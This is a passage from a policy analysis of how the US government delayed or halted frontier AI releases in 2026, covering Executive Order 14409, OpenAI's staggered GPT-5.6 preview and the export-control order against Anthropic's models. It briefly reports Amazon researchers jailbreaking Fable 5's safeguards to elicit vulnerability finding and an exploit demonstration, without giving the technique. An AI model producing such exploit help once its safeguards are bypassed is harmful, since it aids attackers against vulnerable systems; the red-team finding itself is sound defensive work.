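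A narrow safe harbour could answer much of this criticism. It could cover only a hold that has a fixed end date and begins after an outside body has found a specific danger. Discussing prices and customers could remain illegal, and government officials could attend the meetings and publish the reasons for the hold. This would not satisfy developers that wanted a permanent slowdown, but it would be enough to let rivals promise each other not to release a model first during a 30-day hold.

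## Government review by request

Rival developers can't safely agree with each other to delay a release, but a government can ask each of them separately. Officials don't need a statute, a court or proof of danger to make a request, and they can make it days before a launch. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, and the company delayed their general release by 13 days.

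### The price of refusing

A developer that turns down a request pays no fine. It does have to consider what else the government could do to it.

Suppose, as before, that each day on the market is worth $20 million to a developer, and officials ask it to wait 13 days. Agreeing costs $260 million. If the developer launches anyway, the government might use another legal power to take the model offline at once for 19 days, which is how long a US export control order kept Anthropic's models off the market that June. That would cost the developer $380 million, or $120 million more than agreeing. Refusing therefore has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks the chance of such an order is below 68%. If a shutdown would also drive away customers worth $1 billion, that threshold falls to 19%.

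A request therefore carries more weight when it comes from a government that has recently shut down someone else's model.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing powerful models before release. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it were poor at hacking.

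The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under another part of the order, agencies should help operators including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

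In the order, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out that public release usually follows the partner stage, so the delay for everyone else can exceed 30 days. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, and it doesn't cover what happens if officials are still testing on day 30. However, a developer may lose no time if it gives the government a nearly finished model while completing its own safety work.

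The main change from the May draft was the length of the review. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* reports that Trump withdrew that draft because he feared a longer review would hold back AI development.

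The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This prevents agencies from treating the order as a source of licensing power. Officials have since cited it as a ban on licensing, but it is narrower than that, and another clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic. This did not breach the order's text, though it was hard to reconcile with the spirit of a voluntary scheme.

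The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. A company that cooperates fully has no guarantee that the government won't intervene against its model. A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper Dawn that the government had tested Claude Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's model with safeguards for public use, and approved its deployment before the launch on 9 June. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the launch.

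### Earlier agreements on testing

The government already had early access to some models. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit new models to CAISI for testing, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to do the same by the time Trump signed the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the 2024 agreements as giving the government access to major new models before and after public release. Those agreements didn't provide for publishing the test results.

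An access agreement lets testers examine a model but gives them no say in when the developer releases it. The executive order went further by giving officials a role in choosing the first outside users. According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary scheme could still fail if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or the review were too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also create a target for attackers.

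### How the GPT-5.6 preview worked

The first big test came before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company expected it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

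The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June, two days before the planned launch, and wanted to be sure all relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware relays a harsher account, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without the agencies' approval. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources.

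OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview of all three GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo first reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) and also quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold). OpenAI's public announcement was milder, mentioning partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, when asked how this worked, OpenAI said it sent names to the government and the government gave feedback. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders can't tell whether officials turned anyone down.

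Altman had wanted an open launch. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral. In its announcement, OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from users, developers, defenders and partners abroad. The company said it had agreed to the process because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

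The government made its request even though OpenAI had placed Sol, the most capable of the three models, below the "Critical" level of its safety policy. OpenAI did so because Sol had not produced a complete working exploit on its own in the company's tests, though it had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

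The hold was also broader than that reason suggests. It covered Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. If Terra was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, holding it back prevented very little. But OpenAI also reported strong gains in cyber capability across all three models when they had more time to reason, so officials may have had good reason to include Terra.

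During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI announced a launch date that night. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. OpenAI opened the preview to users worldwide at about the same time (Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*) and made the model generally available on 9 July.

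| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Three models, before the threshold was due |
| Government's early access | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | About a month of previews before 26 June |
| Choice of first customers | Developer and government together | OpenAI sent names and the government approved them |
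| Length of the partner stage | No limit | 13 days |
| Permission for general release | Not required | A "green light", according to a source, which the White House denied |

The order already gave the government a role in choosing partners, but it contains nothing about asking for official approval before public release. Quartz (2026) was therefore only partly right to report that the restricted launch went beyond the order's framework.

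### What changed in 13 days

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities impressive (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, according to Fortune (2026). Neither report lists the changes.

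Comparing OpenAI's June announcement with its statement at general release gives some idea of what the changes might have been. The later statement said that users in one of its access programmes would need hardware-backed passkeys, physical devices that prove who is logging in, to keep using its most cyber-focused models. OpenAI was also further restricting access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions, as IT Brief UK reported. The June announcement mentioned neither measure. Both statements mention the 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI used for automated attacks on its own safeguards, so that work came before the preview. The comparison doesn't show which changes the government asked for, or whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

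The 13-day preview was too short to help defenders much. If adversaries need about a year to find a substitute, Commey's formula gives defenders who need a month on average a 34% chance of finishing in time, and those who need three months a 13% chance. The preview also started with only around 20 companies. The delay makes more sense as time for the government to test the model and for OpenAI to fix what the testers found.

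### The secret framework and the Astra review

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would meet companies the next day to discuss it, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

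Officials previewed the framework to some companies but largely left out developers of open-source models, and by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

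OpenAI's next major model, Astra, went through a review under the new arrangements. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. According to *ألتمان*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the model built a complete attack on a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development in August after early tests suggested it might reach this level.

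Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the process productive. He said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). He didn't say how long the review took or what officials found. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly soon but reserve its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

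The public therefore knew less about the review of Astra than about the review of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous. The review may have been quiet because the process had become routine and OpenAI had arrived with better safeguards, or because officials had asked for less. Outsiders have no good way to tell which without the framework or any published result.

OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company made that decision itself, so the delay isn't evidence that government review can stop a release.

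### Why a developer says yes

The most obvious source of pressure is the order the Commerce Department issued against Anthropic on 12 June, two weeks before OpenAI accepted a restriction it had not expected. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the order an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The think tank is centre-left and often criticises Trump, and it has no inside evidence of what OpenAI was thinking, but OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to its closest competitor.

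Government contracts are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. A developer with such a contract has something to lose if its relations with the government worsen, even if no official mentions it. Government testing may also start to help developers win contracts. In May the business bulletin SEN-X (2026) predicted that federal, defence and perhaps health and finance buyers would start to require models that the government had tested.

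Unresolved dealings with the government can have the same effect. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Anthropic was in a weaker position because it was fighting the blacklisting in court while negotiating to get its models back online. None of this proves that officials linked these matters to a release date, but a company in such talks has a reason to be agreeable even if no one makes the link.

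The secrecy of the tests adds a little pressure to take part. hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials also help choose the first partners, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage.

However, OpenAI had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with fear. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. On the day Trump signed the order, Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and OpenAI published a paper calling for CAISI to conduct mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder observes that mandatory tests could favour large companies that can afford them. A review also protects the company politically, because it is harder to blame the company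 alone if something goes wrong with a model the government has examined (The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

OpenAI was probably willing to have its model tested and gave way on the customer list. Neither the GPT-5.6 preview nor the Astra review shows what would happen to a developer that refused, because OpenAI complied both times. A foreign developer of open-weight models would face much less of this pressure. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, and a request from Washington would have given it little reason to wait.

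### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps have called the arrangement a licensing system without a law behind it. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, said the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The White House replies that it neither requires nor grants permission.

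A company that launched a model without government approval would break no licensing law, but if it believes the government would punish it through some other power, it needs approval in practice. Unlike with a formal licence, nobody has to write the rules down. A developer can usually appeal against losing a licence, but if it has agreed to a request, there is no decision to appeal against. It also may not want to argue in public that it was pressured into agreeing.

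Altman's objection that the government picked the customers also concerns competition. A company that gets a frontier model two weeks before its rivals may gain little, but the advantage grows with the length of the preview. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) put the number of organisations with approved access at about 100 in August, with no published criteria for joining them. She worries that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never be able to negotiate for a place. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting his own party use a new model before an election while secretly denying it to the other party. Nobody has reported this happening, but no published rule would prevent it.

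There is a reasonable case for giving officials some part in choosing customers. They may know which water companies or banks are most exposed, and which applicants have links to a hostile state. They could use that knowledge to set public criteria and object to particular applicants, without approving every customer.

The government has a stronger case for keeping its tests secret than for keeping its threshold secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn something useful. But De Mooy notes that for decades US export rules have publicly stated how strong encryption must be before it needs a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on a model's capabilities or the computing used to train it. Computing is easy to measure, but a developer can stay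 just under a limit or improve a model after its main training with little extra computing, so officials can use this measure only to decide which models to examine. She also cites a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which would mean the public could see neither the standard nor the results.

The unequal treatment of developers is harder to judge because there are few cases. OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos. Yet the White House asked OpenAI for a limited launch, while the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users after it had released its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the action against Anthropic as part of a long feud. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the government's approach "ad hoc,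 personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". A more charitable explanation is that officials were improvising and had learned from Anthropic's case to step in before a launch. The GPT-5.6 request suggests that they would restrict companies other than Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they would treat favoured and disliked companies alike.

A review run by one country also leaves users elsewhere waiting on its decisions, and the order doesn't mention those users. OpenAI's preview reached users worldwide only in its last days. When the government partly relaxed its order against Anthropic in late June, it let only selected US organisations use Mythos 5. A hospital in Germany may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, and attackers can reach both. Altman said that working with safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. The secret framework may hinder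 that work if it does limit sharing with foreign governments.

The arguments for requests are speed and flexibility. The White House had no statute that let it pause a model for being dangerous, and the bills to create that power had not passed. A request limited the GPT-5.6 launch within days, and OpenAI could end the preview as soon as the testing and talks were done. The request also did less damage than the order against Anthropic, since some customers could use the model throughout and nobody lost a service they relied on. Officials can change their methods after each case, while a law written in June 2026 might have fixed a threshold that was out of date by September.

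Even the critics accept part of this argument. De Mooy thinks it reasonable in principle for a government to review models with advanced hacking abilities before release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power along with requirements for disclosure and court review. They disagree with the administration mainly about how much discretion officials should have in reviewing and restricting models.

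De Mooy's proposals would keep most of the speed. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model. Officials would choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a short delay to gather more evidence. They would give written reasons and allow appeals. De Mooy doesn't mention it, but the time limit should start only when the testers have the access they need. Otherwise, a developer that wants to launch could use up the time by answering their questions slowly.

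The administration could adopt a time limit like this without waiting for Congress. The limit would also force officials to make clear whether they were requesting a delay or ordering one. If they still thought on the last day that a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to name a legal power to block the release and defend its use.

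## Orders under export control law

On 12 June 2026, US officials told Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released three days earlier. Anthropic kept it running, but by about ten that night a Commerce Department order had made the company switch off two models for all customers worldwide. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The order worked within hours, but no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

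### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

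The report that set off the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

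Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

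Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off all users. When Amodei realised this, he called back Lutnick, who told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's version in a post quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military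 intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. When Anthropic later tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The first statement hadn't mentioned that demonstration, so the finding was somewhat more serious than the company first made it sound.

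Anthropic and the administration were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at the marginal risk, meaning what the jailbreak added to tools people already had. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, which is a judgement about the model behind the safeguards. A small gap in the safeguards might be a sign of larger, undiscovered ones, and officials could reasonably worry about those. But nobody has published evidence that the Amazon technique, or any other, gave users access to the abilities that made Mythos unusual. From what is public, the report looks like a weak reason to shut down the model.

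It is an even weaker reason for including Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately given that model to selected partners with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those partners were would better explain that part of the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the reporting came from a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the company.

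It is also unclear how much testing the government did before the order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's own review of Fable had found no significant concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. The government has not published those tests, and if it ran them before sending the letter, it had about a day to do so.

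### What defenders lost

By 16 June, more than 125 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). They included Alex Stamos, formerly of Facebook, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The signatories objected that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could keep using other tools.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She argued that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary repair work, which defenders need every day and attackers can also learn from. In her view, nobody could properly stop attackers from learning this way, and trying would only make the model worse for defence (Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*).

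The order hurt some defenders more than others. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the open letter itself argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, most security teams could switch to a similar model for a few weeks. The Glasswing partners had more to lose because they had been using Mythos 5 without most of the safeguards that got in other defenders' way, and Anthropic considered it better than any other model at this work. They lost access for at least two weeks, although a staged release is supposed to help such users first.

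### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. According to a US official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes (Axios). Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday.

On 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models.

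| From | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | Anyone using Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow | The US institutions, with other partners still waiting |

The last row shows that the government kept some influence after the legal control ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a partner in Germany or Japan, but it was still coordinating with the government before sharing it.

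### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris's prediction was therefore partly right. Anthropic closed most of the gap, but doing so made the model less useful to ordinary programmers and defenders.

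Anthropic also listed four commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work:

- Before broad release of a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell officials about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
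- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these requires Anthropic to wait for approval before a launch. Lutnick's letter of 26 June may go further. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not explain what that involved.

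Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a score might have helped in June, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability by Anthropic's account, but Moussouris described it as simple, which would raise its score for ease of use. Companies and officials would still have to agree on how much each criterion counts and what score justifies a shutdown.

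### Licences, is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls items by putting them on a published list, and a company must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to certain countries or customers. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review the applications.

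BIS can act faster and more privately by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Kessler said the letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the other departments. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

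Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before each export, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by News Times (2026). Applying each time can work for a company that sells machines to a few dozen factories, but not for one that offers a chatbot to millions of foreign users. The licence requirement therefore amounted to a ban, although it wasn't formally one.

Americans lost access too, because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a French student in Boston on a temporary visa does, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Business customers would have faced the same problem, since a US bank whose software called Fable 5 could have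 passed the model's answers to foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for indirect access of this kind, including through resellers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

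### Is using a model an export?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thought the order was at least plausible on its face. He considered a model's weights the best fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them. He also saw an argument for controlling some of the model's answers, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models rather than particular kinds of answers.

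Remote use is the weakest part of the government's case. Mayer Brown points out that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no software or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

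Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines a likely government reply, that foreigners can distil a copy of a model from its answers. The essay compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, so the mere possibility of copying shouldn't turn access into a release. The comparison helps less with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For those users, the harder question for the government is what Anthropic sent abroad other than text.

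Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all (Gizmodo). The legal researcher Charlie Bullock said it was on "very shaky legal ground" (Herrera and Nolan). The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it to stop Anthropic from serving a hospital in Canada.

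These arguments arise because export law controls what leaves the country and who receives it, and is not a general power to ban unsafe products. An American criminal in Ohio could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one, but a citizen's use of the model at home is not an export. Officials who were worried about a safety flaw had to describe it as a risk of diversion to foreign armies. They lifted the order after Anthropic improved a safety filter, which suggests that safety was at least a large part of their concern.

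The department could create a firmer basis for future orders. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models above stated technical thresholds, using its holding category for newly controlled items. Every US developer would then face the same rule. But the question about remote use would still need an answer, probably from Congress.

### Speech, due process and the courts

US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so Herrera and Nolan ask whether the order could withstand a First Amendment challenge. A hosted model is a harder case than a published program because users receive answers and never see the code. The government could reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers, not ideas. No court has decided how far either argument applies to an AI model.

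The due process complaint is that Anthropic had an hour and a half to respond to a threat that, by its account, nobody had described. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted.

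Such questions are hard to take to court. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that an order breaches the Constitution or plainly exceeds the department's powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court declined to take a Chinese textile company off an export blacklist while its case continued, because the company hadn't shown that officials had broken a clear limit in the law.

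Legion LegalTech, a software company with staff in Canada, was an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

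A court can issue an emergency ruling on a short hold within days, but a full decision usually takes months. By then a 30-day hold is over, and the case may be moot. The department could therefore impose several such holds without ever having to prove that it had the power to impose them.

### How well it works as a means of enforcement

The order took effect quickly. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the models were off by Friday night, less than five hours after the letter arrived. No US statute then in force could have done this for a safety reason. The government was fast partly because it skipped steps that might have improved the decision, such as formally consulting other departments or giving Anthropic the evidence.

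Lutnick's requirement applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A developer that checked its customers' identity and nationality could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI already checks the identity of some security customers. If such checks became common, an export order would no longer stop a general release inside the United States, and officials who wanted to stop one would need a different law.

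The first version of the order was crude. It treated a bank defending its own network like an anonymous user abroad, and it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from a model they might have helped to fix. The June 26 letter was much more precise, in effect creating a staged release with a list of approved organisations. Lutnick could probably have started with that arrangement, which would have let the vetted US partners keep Mythos 5 while the government examined Fable 5's safeguards.

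The order cost Anthropic sales and disrupted its customers. It also frustrated European officials and other allies, who found that they depended on decisions in Washington, as Semafor reports. *Fable's Return and Fallout* points out that countries in that position have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. If they do, future US orders will affect fewer users.

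Anthropic complied the same day, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a developer defied an order. The penalties would be far stronger than those in the state AI laws. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In the earlier example, a developer gained $600 million by launching 30 days early. If the department could count each foreign customer as one violation, fines of $300,000 for each of 2,000 customers would cancel that gain.

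The weak legal basis leaves such an order open to challenge. A well-funded developer could keep serving its users and argue in court that remote use is not an export, but its executives would risk prison if it lost. Most developers would probably comply first and sue afterwards, so the threat is useful to officials even if they might lose the case. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

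With open weights, the order's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether it arrives before the upload. Putting weights online for anyone to download sends the technology itself abroad, so export law fits this much better than it fits a chatbot. A letter that arrived before the upload could stop a US developer that feared the penalties, although the developer's free speech argument would also be strongest here, because it would be publishing something. After the upload, the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software might put the weights outside export law, and copies would already be on private machines in many countries. A developer that expected a letter would therefore have a reason to publish sooner.

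Export law is even weaker against a foreign developer. It controls what leaves the United States, so it gave the Commerce Department no direct way to stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China or Americans from downloading it.

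## Laws that would let a court or regulator hold a release

Export law let US officials take a model offline within hours, but only by treating a safety problem as one of foreign access. A law written for dangerous models could set out who may start a hold, what they must prove, how long it lasts and where the developer can appeal. As of December 2026, no US statute does this, though several bills in Congress would. The European Union has had an enforceable power since August, and China requires clearance before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public.

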